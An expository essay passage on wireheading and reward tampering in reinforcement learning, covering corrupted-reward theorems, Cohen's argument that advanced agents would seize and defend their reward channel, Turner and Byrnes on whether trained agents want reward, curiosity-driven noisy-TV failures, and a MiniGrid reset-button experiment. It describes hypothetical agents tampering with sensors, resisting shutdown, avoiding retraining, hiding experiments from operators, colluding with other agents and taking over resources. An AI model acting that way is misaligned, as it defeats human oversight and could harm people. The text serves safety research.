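Reg(π) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. In other words, even the cleverest policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the most foolish policy available. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

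The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. In world A, both readings are true. In world B, the shower is really worth 0 and baking 0.4, but corruption produces the same two readings. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the shower misses nothing in world A, but in world B it misses 40 points from baking. If it always bakes, the losses are reversed. Splitting the time evenly misses 20 points in each world, half of 40, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss across the two.

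Everitt and colleagues admit that the theorem is not surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. Their second result is more troubling because it holds under much more favourable assumptions. The agent can reach every state and stay there, high rewards are common, and only a few states are corrupt. The agent also knows that rewards may be corrupt, so it aims for true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. They still construct cases in which this agent explores every state and then stays forever in the one that looks best, which is corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward per step, as an ordinary reward maximiser can.

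These cases show that telling an agent to care about the true reward isn't enough if all its evidence comes through the corrupted channel. The agent also needs evidence from another source, such as information about the shower that it receives outside the shower. Everitt and colleagues built the cases to be as bad as possible, so they don't show how often a real agent would fail like this.

### Does reward track the world or the message?

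In the shower example, the agent can't tell which reward is true. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent would collect evidence that favours the wrong one.

The paper's main example assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to the agent as its reward. After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, which two hypotheses explain equally well. The first is that reward equals the number on the box, and so depends on how good the world is. The second is that reward equals the number the camera sees, and so depends on what is in front of the camera.

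The agent can test this by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it between the box and the camera. If reward tracks the world, the paper should make no difference. But the reward goes up to 1, because the computer passes on whatever number the camera reads. This result contradicts the first hypothesis, so from then on the agent does best by maximising the number in front of the camera. Any similar experiment would have the same result, since every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that".

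In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggests giving the agent counterexamples by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The message hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data too. This version is a bit more complicated, and Cohen thinks it would be worth studying whether designers could add enough complications to make an agent ignore it. Until someone shows that they can, such counterexamples can't be relied on to solve the problem.

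The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in the interview and describes circumstances in which most of them would fail:

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of finding out | Agents designed to be pessimistic about anything new |
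| It does not start with a huge bias towards the world hypothesis | Chess, where "winning pays" is far simpler than a theory about computers and the people watching them |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would let it secure its reward | An agent that can only show text to one person in a sealed room |
| A sufficiently advanced agent would beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Agents not much more capable than the people guarding them |

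Some critics reject the premise that a trained agent will try to maximise reward. They argue that training uses reward to select behaviour, much as a breeder picks the best dog in a litter, so the agent may never think about reward at all. Cohen replies that no agent could become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

For those who accept that the agent cares about its reward, the third assumption seems the most open to dispute. Cohen thinks the message hypothesis requires almost nothing extra of an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work. That is plausible for an agent that manages computer systems, but less so for one that tends a garden. Whether the assumption holds also depends on which explanations the learning method tends to favour, and the argument gives no way to measure that.

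The fourth assumption is less secure than it looks, because the experiment that would settle the question is itself a small act of tampering. An agent that holds a piece of paper in front of its camera may alarm its operators, who might then switch it off. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to think of a less risky experiment. It would have to be one that people don't notice or don't mind.

### Would a wireheaded agent be harmless?

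An agent that has its maximum reward may still act to protect it if something could take it away. The agent in Aslanides's maze stopped once it had its maximum reward, but nothing in the maze could take that reward away. If the office robot also stopped, beside its open cabinet, the designers would lose some cleaning and the price of a robot. But people in an office are likely to switch off a robot that has stopped working, which would end its reward.

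In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. They added a survival agent, which scores a point on every step as long as its code remains in its original form. The delusion box is of little use to this agent, because false observations don't warn it of real threats. They then considered a reward seeker with a box, in a simplified world where its code can change only by being replaced with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to show zero. This reward seeker gets its maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, so it scores the same as the survival agent and has the same best behaviour, which is to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case and don't present it as a general theorem, but the same logic applies whenever someone could take away a reward that the agent has secured.

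Suppose the robot gives itself a reward of 1 on every step, with a discount factor γ of 0.999, and each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone permanently disconnects it. The seized channel is then worth about 500. If the robot can reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, the channel is worth about 909, and at 1 in 100,000 it is worth about 990. With no risk it would be worth 1,000. Each reduction in risk adds less value than the last, but still adds some. More importantly, guarding the channel no longer takes time away from earning reward, as it did before the break-in, because the robot now receives 1 per step whatever else it does.

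Cohen and Hutter extend this reasoning in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. The agent can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it would build a fortress around the camera and compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. If it won, people would have no energy left to live on. They conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

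The first part of this argument is much stronger than the last. An agent needs little more than a long horizon and a threat to its reward channel to have reason to guard it. It would take all the energy on Earth only if it could beat everyone else, lost no reward by expending effort, and responded to tiny improvements in its chances. In the example above, removing the last 1 in 100,000 of risk raises the total by about 1%. An exact maximiser would pursue that 1%, but a real agent's estimates might not be accurate enough to detect it. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* questions the broader attempt to prove mathematically that artificial agents are likely to seek power. The argument that an agent would go to such lengths to guard its reward does not rest on those theorems alone, but it needs a similar conclusion.

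If the robot could edit its stored estimate of its total future reward and set it to the maximum, every plan would look perfect to it. It would have no reason to prefer guarding the cabinet to lying on the floor, and it would be harmless. This is a better argument for the passive picture than the comparison with addicts, but it doesn't show that the robot would choose to make the edit. Before the edit, its planning still works, and it can predict that a robot on the floor will soon be switched off and earn nothing more. One of the podcast's hosts raised a similar objection with Cohen, saying that an agent would surely find it easier to change a number in its own memory than to take over the world. Cohen answered that the agent would have to do both, because if it only changed the number, people might shut it down and its reward would end.

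So the harmless outcome is most likely if the agent blunders, plans only a short way ahead, or maximises the stored number instead of the rewards it predicts, and designers should not count on that outcome.

### Addiction without the impairment

Ring and Orseau compare their reward seeker to a human drug user, but note that it can still reason and receive information about the world. The box has to change only the reward and can leave the rest of the observation intact. Their goal seeker and prediction seeker are closer to human drug users, because they have to replace their observations and so lose information about the world.

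The same distinction applies to the cleaning robot. If it caps its lens, it can't see the caretaker coming to remove the cap. If it writes a 1 into its reward memory instead, its camera still works and it can watch the door. The danger of a wireheaded machine therefore depends partly on which target it has attacked, because covering a sensor tends to cause some of the impairment that people expect from addiction, while overwriting the reward signal causes none.

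A machine may also lack the competing interests that help people to recover. The addicts Levy describes mostly quit once something else in their lives became rewarding enough. An agent that only maximises its reward, and already receives the maximum, can't get more reward from anything else.

Cohen does not expect small rebellions before a large one. An agent still too weak to win would be switched off as soon as it did anything alarming, so it does better to keep working, like the robot whose chance of success was 0.6 or less. If that is right, years of good behaviour from weaker agents would be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. The argument is also hard to test, because it implies that agents will behave well until one is strong enough to cause a disaster.

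Cohen also doesn't expect other machines to restrain such an agent. If they too are reward maximisers, it can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally matched agents, for example, could share a defence against asteroids while each giving up little. Designers could set up two agents so that one gains whenever the other loses, but Cohen considers that unstable because one of them would eventually get ahead. This part of the argument applies only if the other machines are themselves reward maximisers.

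### Bounded rewards and short horizons

Capping the reward makes seizure less attractive. If a seized channel could deliver a reward of 1,000 per step instead of 1, the break-even horizon in the first example would fall from 12.5 steps to just over 5. A cap also removes any reason to keep writing larger numbers after seizure. But an agent at the cap can improve its prospects only by making its reward last longer, so any further effort goes into protecting its control of the channel.

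Designers could also set the cap on reward at the level the robot already gets for good work. Seizing the channel would then not increase its reward, and the robot would have no reason to do it if that reward were perfectly secure. But people might change how the robot is rewarded, move it to a harder office or scrap it, so a robot with a long horizon could still seize the channel to protect its future reward.

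A short horizon works more directly. In the first example, a robot that cares about only the next twelve steps never breaks into the cabinet. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would try to take over the world, because an hour isn't long enough. The agent can still learn from everything that happened in earlier hours, because the horizon limits only what it cares about.

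But a short horizon offers little protection against quick tampering. Covering a lens takes one step, and with an honest reward of 0.6, it increases the total reward for any robot that looks three steps ahead. The agent may also be able to interfere with the timer that marks the end of its hour. In that case, Cohen warns, designers should ask how long it would take to break the clock rather than to conquer the world. A robot that ignores everything beyond the next hour will also ignore useful work whose benefits come later, such as fixing the leak that makes the floor dirty every morning.

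## Does learning from reward make an agent want reward?

The break-in example assumes that the robot compares plans by the reward it predicts from each, so it opens the cabinet once it predicts more reward from doing so. Training adjusts an agent to get more reward, but the trained agent may choose its actions on other grounds, and might then leave an unguarded reward channel alone.

### Reward as a force on the policy

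In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's policy but need not be what the policy aims at. The argument is easiest to follow for policy-gradient training, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, an action changes the policy by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, α is the learning rate and R is the reward that followed. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*.

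Suppose a new cleaning robot mops half the spills it meets and rolls past the rest. It mops one and receives a reward of 1. If α is 1 and a single number controls the choice through the standard S-shaped curve, the chance of mopping the next spill rises from 50% to about 62%, and a second rewarded mopping raises it to about 71%. In each update, R scales the change and is not used again. The policy doesn't have to predict the reward or even receive it as an input. The robot now mops more often, but the formula doesn't determine whether it does so out of habit, to get a dry floor or to get the reward.

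Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, for example, it would choose the reward over the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Turner predicted that policy-gradient training would not produce agents whose main aim is reward.

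This doesn't make such training safe. If the robot capped its lens by accident and received a high reward, the same formula would make capping more likely. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO. AIXI and its relatives are designed to plan for reward, so the results about them don't conflict with his prediction.

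### Replies to Turner

Some argue that training, together with the developers who tune it, keeps the highest-scoring agents, and that agents aiming at reward should eventually outscore the rest. Cohen makes a version of this argument in answer to his critics. Turner answers that other aims will probably form first and that the agent will then protect them. An agent that already cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would turn it into an agent that leaves rubbish lying around, so it doesn't press the button. Turner's answer requires that the agent understand its own training and that its early aims be strong enough to influence its behavior.

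Another reply uses a game with two levers, only one of which gives reward. The experimenter trains a network to pull that lever and then swaps the levers. A simple network needs more training after every swap to unlearn its old choice. A recurrent network, which has a memory and also receives its past rewards as input, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even with its weights frozen. Model-free training can therefore produce a policy that uses the rewards it receives to decide what to do next. The game can't show that the network prefers reward to the task, because the task is to get reward. But a policy that switches to whichever lever gives reward would probably switch to a rigged lever too.

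Turner now accepts the most damaging objection to his argument. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its aims were forming. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he writes that thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start and grow stronger whenever they lead to reward. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

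Commenters on Turner's 2025 post disagree about how much this matters. One distinguishes a "true" reward optimiser, which would overwrite the reward number in memory if it could, from a "weak" one, which does whatever would make the untampered reward function give a higher output. A weak optimiser assigned to clean an office would throw a sheet over the messes and might well cap its lens, but would have no reason to rewrite the program that counts the messes. The commenter thinks the two would behave almost identically except in the rare situations where they could change the number. Another replies that the difference affects what designers should work on, because protecting the reward function matters much more if the agent is a true reward optimiser. That seems right to me about tampering, though both kinds of agent would leave the office dirty.

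### A planner with an editor

Turner's argument leaves out agents that plan with a model of the world. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI built on the brain's learning methods might behave, describes such agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). His agent learns how the world works and learns to predict rewards, but it can't use the reward function to calculate the reward for a hypothetical situation.

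Byrnes divides this agent into a planner, which picks the plan it currently finds most desirable, and a "demon", which edits the planner's desires to match the reward signal. If the planner gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. In the example of the robot at the kitchen door, the desires are the learned values and the demon is the rule that corrects them using the prediction error.

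The demon has no understanding of the world or of what the desires mean, so it has to use crude rules, such as crediting an unexpected reward to whatever the planner is thinking about at the time. The planner and the demon together tend towards higher reward, but the planner by itself pursues whatever the demon has made desirable so far.

On Byrnes's account, the cleaning robot judges a plan to cap the lens by its present values, which may favor clean floors. Knowing that a capped lens would bring more reward therefore doesn't make the robot want to cap it. Cohen's agent differs because it chooses its plan using everything it learns about where reward comes from.

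### Can the signal itself become desirable?

An agent that knows it has a reward signal could come to desire the signal. Byrnes lists three considerations that affect whether this happens:

- **Timing.** Credit may go mainly to things that come slightly before the unexpected reward. A sweet in the hand fits this pattern better than the reward signal does.
- **Finders keepers.** Once some concept predicts a reward well, the prediction error disappears and the demon stops editing. The first good predictor therefore tends to keep the credit.
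- **Priors.** The learning process may favour simple functions of what the senses report over abstract ideas. Byrnes bases this on a difference between two brain regions and says that he is still confused about how it works.

The last of these could favour the reward signal in some machines. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker receives its reward as part of its observations, so the simplest sensory predictor available to it may be the reward reading. For a child, the taste of a sweet is a simpler cue than a signal in the brain, which is an abstract idea.

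Byrnes illustrates the finders-keepers effect with sweets, and invented numbers show how it works. Suppose each sweet gives a child a reward of 10, and each time the value the child has learned for sweets moves a fifth of the way towards that reward. Starting from 0, the value rises to 2, then 3.6, and reaches 9.88 after twenty sweets. Later the child learns in a biology lesson that sweets are pleasant because of a certain signal in the brain. From then on the child thinks of both sweets and the signal while eating, so both could get credit for the reward, but only 0.12 of it is still unpredicted. If they share that equally, sweets end up with a value of 9.94 and the signal with 0.06, so the child still wants sweets despite knowing what makes them pleasant.

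This is the blocking effect from the animal experiments. Other histories would give the signal more value:

| What happens | Final value of sweets | Final value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The child learns about the signal after twenty sweets | 9.94 | 0.06 |
| The child knows about the signal from the first sweet | 5 | 5 |
| Half the sweets are duds, and a scanner shows the child when the signal occurs | 0 | 10 |
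| After the first history, an electrode repeatedly triggers the signal without a sweet | 9.94 | 10 |

The second history resembles that of a language model that has read about reward before it receives any. In the third, the agent comes to want the signal because sweets no longer predict reward well, which suggests that an agent is more likely to want its signal when its task is poorly correlated with reward. In the last, the first jolt alone raises the signal's value from 0.06 to about 2. A drug that worked as Redish proposed would also overcome the finders-keepers effect, because its prediction error would never reach zero and the agent's values would keep changing.

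An agent might come to want reward without any new experience. Byrnes allows that the planner can imagine a course of events, detect a mismatch between its values and its predicted rewards, and change one to match the other. If the biology lesson had altered the child's predictions of reward, imagining an electrode might be enough to make it attractive. Byrnes thinks, however, that only the demon, working from real rewards, can systematically attach desires to things in the world. Whether that holds for a particular machine depends on whether its reward predictions can be updated by facts as well as by rewards, which is up to its designers.

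### Weak and strong wireheading drives

In Byrnes's terms, an agent with a weak wireheading drive wants higher reward, other things being equal, while an agent with a strong one wants only higher reward. He expects most agents of this design to have the weak kind, because credit will sometimes be assigned while the planner is thinking about the signal, but also while it is thinking about food, friends and everything else that goes with reward. He suggests that almost all people have roughly a weak drive, since they like to feel good but also care about other things.

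Even a weak drive for reward could lead to tampering. Suppose the cleaning robot values a clean office at 10 and a high reward reading at 2, so it won't give up the office for the reading. If it can clean the office and also write a high number into its reward memory, the combination is worth 12, and it has no reason not to tamper unless tampering conflicts with something else it values. The demon would then receive the false reward and raise the value the robot places on tampering. With a false reward of 1,000 on every step, the weak drive would soon become close to a strong one, and the office would count for almost nothing by comparison.

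An agent without either drive may still be unsafe. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers an agent that gets reward when a person presses a button on the wall. He predicts that after seeing the button pressed a few times, the agent will want the person to press it. The button is an object in the world, and the agent has no particular interest in the wire behind it, so this desire is no more wireheading than wanting to eat when hungry. But a powerful agent would have good reason to seize the button and get rid of anyone who might disconnect it, much as Cohen's agent would with its camera.

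### Why most people decline drugs

Many people know that a drug would feel intensely pleasant and still don't want it. If people learn from reward, this needs explaining, and there are at least four candidates.

People judge a future by the values they have now. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines a man who is years into a campaign to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a psychedelic drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wouldn't finish the campaign once he was content. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for a similar reason. He uses the term "deliberate incomplete exploration" for cases where an agent avoids a situation because it doesn't want its desires to change.

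Another explanation is lack of experience. As Byrnes puts it, people become addicted by trying drugs, not by learning that they exist. He has never taken cocaine, so its reward has not shaped his values. He is confident that it would produce intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him mostly indifferent.

A commenter on one of Byrnes's 2025 posts proposed instead that people stay attached to the world because evolution, a much longer learning process that continues after any one creature dies, built that attachment into them. On this view, a creature that learned only from its own rewards would drift towards the reward signal as it became more intelligent. An unintelligent agent would be satisfied with a video of someone pressing its reward button. A more intelligent one would want the real button pressed, and an even more intelligent one would notice the wire behind it.

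Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video because no reward follows it, much as a depressed person stops playing a favourite jazz record after feeling nothing from it. He agreed that the wire is an attractor, since an agent that shorted it once would want to do so again. But before that first time, even an agent that understood the wire perfectly would still favour the button, and shorting the wire would make it stop caring about the button. Byrnes also pointed out that evolution shapes behaviour partly through reward, for example by making heights frightening and leaving each person to learn how to avoid them.

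The last explanation comes from a commenter on Turner's 2025 post, who suspects that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward. They cost money, ruin health and make it harder to get anything else. If people could wirehead reliably, the commenter thinks, many would try it. Another commenter cites obesity, which has spread as food has become more rewarding. But obesity fits Byrnes's explanation equally well, since people who overeat want food, which comes before the reward.

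Inexperience can't fully explain why people resist addictive drugs, because most people who try them don't lose control. Something must compete with the drug after the first dose, and present values are the obvious candidate. Evolution helps explain why people find so many different things rewarding, but it couldn't have prepared anyone for electrodes or purified cocaine. It is hardest to tell whether people resist drugs because of their present values or because drugs are a bad strategy for getting future reward, since real drugs threaten both a person's projects and their future pleasures. A drug with no side effects, no risk and a guaranteed supply would separate these explanations. People guided by present values would often refuse it if it weakened their attachment to their children or their work, while people guided by future reward would take it.

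Present values also give less protection than the disarmament example suggests. Byrnes calls an agent's tendency to preserve its goals a very strong default but not an inevitability, since people often welcome changes in what they want and attribute them to getting older and wiser. An agent may also fail to prevent a change it would have refused. The longer the demon edits an agent's desires, the more closely they fit the reward function, including its errors. Byrnes counts wireheading as a special case of this. An agent could also protect bad values in the same way, and so resist correction.

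### Reward as a means

An agent can pursue reward without caring about it. Suppose the operators retrain the cleaning robot whenever its daily reward falls below a certain level, and the robot has come to care mainly about watering the office plants. If it understands the arrangement, it will clean thoroughly so that the operators don't change its values. To an observer, it will look like a robot that wants reward or one that wants clean floors.

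Turner notes that even an agent's stated reasoning may not show whether it wants reward for its own sake. If a language model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?* (2025), a debate Byrnes wrote with himself, includes a similar dispute about a real experiment. The optimist cites the experiment as a case in which a language model seemed to protect its harmlessness instead of chasing future reward, and the pessimist rejects that interpretation.

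The two motives lead to different behavior when reward no longer affects training. The plant-watering robot would stop working for reward once it believed retraining was over, whereas a robot that wanted reward for its own sake would carry on. The two kinds of agent may also respond differently to an unexpectedly large reward. In Byrnes's model, a reward that matches expectations leaves desires unchanged, so an agent that wants to keep its values has reason to prefer a predictable reward, while an agent that wants reward for its own sake would take the larger one.

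### What an experiment would show

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever the robot has cleaned the office. The robot understands the wiring, has never touched it, and gets a chance to short the wire safely and unseen. The views above predict different results:

| View | Before it has ever shorted the wire | After one accidental short | If the button is pressed but disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
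| Ideal reward maximiser | Shorts the wire if that pays more | Does it again | Loses interest once it knows |
| Turner, for policy-gradient training | Usually keeps cleaning | Becomes more likely to short it, if training continues | Keeps cleaning until training changes the habit |
| Byrnes, for model-based agents | Leaves the wire alone and wants the button pressed | Wants to short it again | Wants the press at first, then gradually loses interest |
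| Byrnes's commenter | Shorts the wire once it is intelligent enough | Does it again | Loses interest once it understands |

The first column matters most, and to test it an experimenter would have to keep any accidental short out of the training history. Repeating the test with more capable agents would also help, because Byrnes's commenter expects the result to change as understanding improves, while Byrnes thinks understanding alone isn't enough.

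Turner says his prediction would be proved wrong if someone published a system that chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time, across a wide range of tasks, and that also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught the system to maximise reward. A second, stricter prediction concerns whether such a system learned this behaviour from reward or from stories about AI. One way to test this would be to repeat the result with a model that had never read anything about AI.

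## What happens when an agent can satisfy its own drives directly?

Designers often give an agent an intrinsic reward in addition to the extrinsic reward for its task. The agent's own software generates the intrinsic reward, for instance when the agent sees something new or relieves an artificial hunger. Like the extrinsic reward, it is meant to follow from particular events, so it is another signal that the agent could trigger without those events.

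### Why designers add drives

Trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a reward only when the whole building is clean. A new robot that moves at random will almost certainly never clean the whole building, so it will have no rewards to learn from.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With this reward alone, it never reached the goal. When the experimenters added a curiosity reward, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

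Their curiosity reward is also a prediction error, but the agent is predicting what it will see next, not how much reward it will get. The less likely the agent thought its next observation was, the more it earns. A familiar room is easy to predict and pays almost nothing, so the agent moves on to places it doesn't know. The agent then trains on the sum

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

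where β sets how much curiosity counts.

An agent can make progress on a task with curiosity as its only reward. One version of the agent collected more points than a random player in about 75% of the Atari games tested, although it was never rewarded for the score. In Breakout, it learned to keep the ball in play because losing brought back the same wall of bricks it had already seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers tend to show players new things as they make progress. In a few games, where curiosity had little to do with the score, the agent did worse than the random player.

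### The noisy television

A curiosity reward is meant to measure learning, but an agent can be surprised without learning anything. Suppose an office has a television with 32 channels and a remote control that picks one at random. Even a robot that has memorized every channel can give only a 1 in 32 chance to the one that comes up next, so every press produces 5 bits of surprise. An unfamiliar corridor might produce 20 bits at first, but that falls towards zero as the robot gets to know it. A robot rewarded only for surprise would therefore end up in front of the television.

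Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this happen in ordinary games, so they put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough.

The television is a borderline case of wireheading. The agent does not alter its sensors or its reward program, but it can use the remote control to get reward on demand without the learning that the reward is meant to measure. In this respect, the remote control is rather like the lever in Olds and Milner's experiment.

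Two months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They listed four reasons a prediction can fail: the agent has seen too few examples, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has not found the best predictor. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Their method therefore gives the agent a prediction problem without randomness. A fixed network with random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The list depends only on the picture, so the error should shrink once the agent has seen enough similar pictures. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier methods without special help had found about half.

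A screen of static hardly ever shows the same picture twice, though, so it can stay unfamiliar for a long time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a four-room maze where one room added a random number to every observation. An agent with the random-network bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that explored by pursuing a goal. Even so, its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

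Another remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. An agent that keeps predicting static equally badly has learned nothing, so it gets no reward. This idea dates from the early 1990s, but the early versions required a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a version that requires less. A second network estimates how large the prediction error was before the latest round of learning, and the reward is that estimate minus the present error.

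They tested it on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and displayed random numbers. The extra control reduced the share of possible situations that their agent visited from 77% to 67%. With one of the curiosity rewards from the nine-room maze, the share fell from 91% to 13%. But when there was no noise, four of the six rival methods explored more than theirs, so its resistance to noise may come with weaker exploration in noise-free settings. Hou and colleagues describe robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem, and *CIG* (2026) still tests new methods with televisions that the agent can trigger.

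### A reward that runs out

The television never stops paying, so an obvious precaution is to use an intrinsic reward with a limited total. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe a reward of this kind as a theory of animal motivation. An animal has internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, and each has a set point. The drive, D, is a single number that measures how far these variables are from their set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

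r = D(before) − D(after)

Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the reduction in distance between an animal's internal state and its set points. With a suitable measure of distance, food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one, and eating past the set point is punishing. They prove that an animal that discounts the future and maximises this reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set points. As long as the animal senses its internal state correctly, pursuing the reward signal is the same as looking after its body.

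The total is limited because the intermediate values cancel. Suppose the drive starts at 5 and goes to 3, then 4, then 0. The rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. In general,

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_last−1 − D_last) = D₀ − D_last

This is a telescoping sum. The drive can't go below zero, so the total reward in an episode can't exceed the starting drive, D₀. An agent can let itself get hungry and eat again, but it loses as much reward getting hungry as it gains from eating. Discounting later rewards doesn't raise the limit.

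This limit holds only if the reward follows the agent's actual internal state. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates the benefit of food and water from taste. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Saccharin causes the opposite mistake, because it tastes nourishing but contains no energy. Suppose a hungry animal has a drive of 5 and its brain estimates from the taste that a sip will reduce the drive to 3. The first sip gives a reward of 2, but the drive stays at 5, so the next sip gives 2 as well. The total reward then has no limit unless the animal learns not to rely on the taste.

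Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed amount to the reward, however full the animal is. In their simulations, agents with access to such food kept eating beyond the set point. This added amount resembles the dopamine surge in Redish's equation, but it is part of the reward, so learned predictions can cancel it.

### An agent with a reset button

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Chase Metoyer, November 2026) tested whether the limit protects an artificial agent that can reset its own needs. The experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for success is at most 1 and decreases with the time taken.

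Metoyer gave the agent three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly on every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view relieves the first need a little, while picking something up or opening a door relieves the corresponding need completely. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. This is also the most reward the agent can get from its needs in an episode.

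One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, so taking it on the first step gives the agent the whole 0.75 reward at once. This is input tampering, because the agent directly changes the need levels that the reward function uses, while the function itself stays the same.

The agents learned with PPO for two million steps per run. PPO can normalise its learning signal, which means rescaling it to a standard size within each small batch of experience, and Metoyer tried DoorKey both with and without this step:

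| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey overall, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset action and 2 of 80 solved it with the action.

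Unlike the rats with hypothalamic electrodes, the agents did not press the button compulsively. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press it on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on about 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly in DoorKey, and on 19% or 27% when needs grew faster. Their other choices were close to random too. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they usually wandered until time ran out.

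Few of the agents that failed had learned the task and then lost interest in it. Nearly all of the DoorKey agents reached the goal by chance at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had shown signs of learning the task first.

### Why the best policy would still open the door

An ideal agent with the same button would have solved the task. Suppose it presses once and then takes a 17-step route to the goal, a typical length in DoorKey. The press adds 0.75 to its reward, growing needs subtract at most 0.03 along the way, and reaching the goal on step 18 adds about 0.97. The total is about 1.7 before discounting, while an agent that never reaches the goal can't get more than 0.75, however often it presses.

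Metoyer checked this by comparing routes through 200 DoorKey layouts. In every layout, the best of these routes involved pressing the button once or twice and reaching the goal, and it earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7. On a smaller grid, where the best policy can be computed exactly, pressing the button added only 0.012 to the total when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. The button stopped PPO from learning the task even though an ideal agent would gain almost nothing from it.

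This differs from the robot and the reward cabinet, where breaking in earned more reward than cleaning over a long enough horizon. Here the learner failed to find a policy that clearly earns more reward, so the reward is not at fault, at least in the layouts Metoyer checked.

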